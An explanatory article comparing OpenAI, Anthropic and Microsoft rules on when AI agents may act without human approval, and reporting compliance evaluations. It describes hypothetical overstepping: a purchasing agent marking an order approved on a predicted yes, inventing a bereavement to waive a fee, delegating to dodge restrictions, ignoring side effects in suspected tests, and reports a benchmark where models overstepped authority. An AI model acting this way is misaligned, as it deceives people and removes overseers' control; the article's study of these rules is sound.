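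The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more definite about predictions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage about users who might change their minds on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model can raise the issue and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI wrote this mainly to stop models from paternalistically overriding a request because of what they think the person really wants, but it also applies to a purchasing agent that treats a predicted yes as an approval.

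OpenAI still wants its models to use predictions in less intrusive ways. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers can assume that the user still cares about predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the user correct it. Clubic describes another example, in which a user has asked ChatGPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check once and order it if the user confirms. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask for confirmation.

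The rules are stricter when a model acts for someone. Before booking a business trip to London, ChatGPT should propose limits of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. In another case, the user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

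OpenAI also tells its models not to get around restrictions by delegating to others, and to treat side effects as real even if a task looks like a test. Without the second rule, an agent that suspected it was in a simulation could treat a missing approval as unimportant. At the same time, OpenAI moved its main rule on controlling side effects to a level that users can explicitly override. Infobae reports that this rule now has clearer guidance on authorisation, while thezvi regrets the move. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

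Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says more about the time lost by waiting for a person. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce that delay on long tasks, such as finding a way to ask someone a question, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing to work in the meantime. It advises special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. The purchasing agent would therefore still need to check a scheduling assistant's message that "the manager is fine with it."

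Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose the manager is at lunch and the agent is 99% sure the manager will say yes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would still not let the agent write "approved" on the form. Under OpenAI's rule, the manager hasn't decided yet. Anthropic would have the agent send the question and work on something else, and Microsoft would have it leave the order unplaced if the answer never came.

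### Whether models follow these rules

OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of its Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI's most detailed public measurement of compliance predates that version. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six OpenAI models in March on 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded all the responses using a short description of what compliance meant in each case. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87%.

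Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often the situations arise. GPT-5 Thinking may also have favoured its own responses, which scored highest. More importantly for the purchasing agent, the prompts were short text conversations, mostly about simple everyday situations, and none tested an agent that could take actions. A model could score well on them and still place an order without waiting for the manager to get back from lunch and answer.

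AuthorizationBench tested agents that could act, but not against any company's written rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's own harness, had the lowest rate of overstepping, at 10.5%. Microsoft had not used its draft in training when it published the draft, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.
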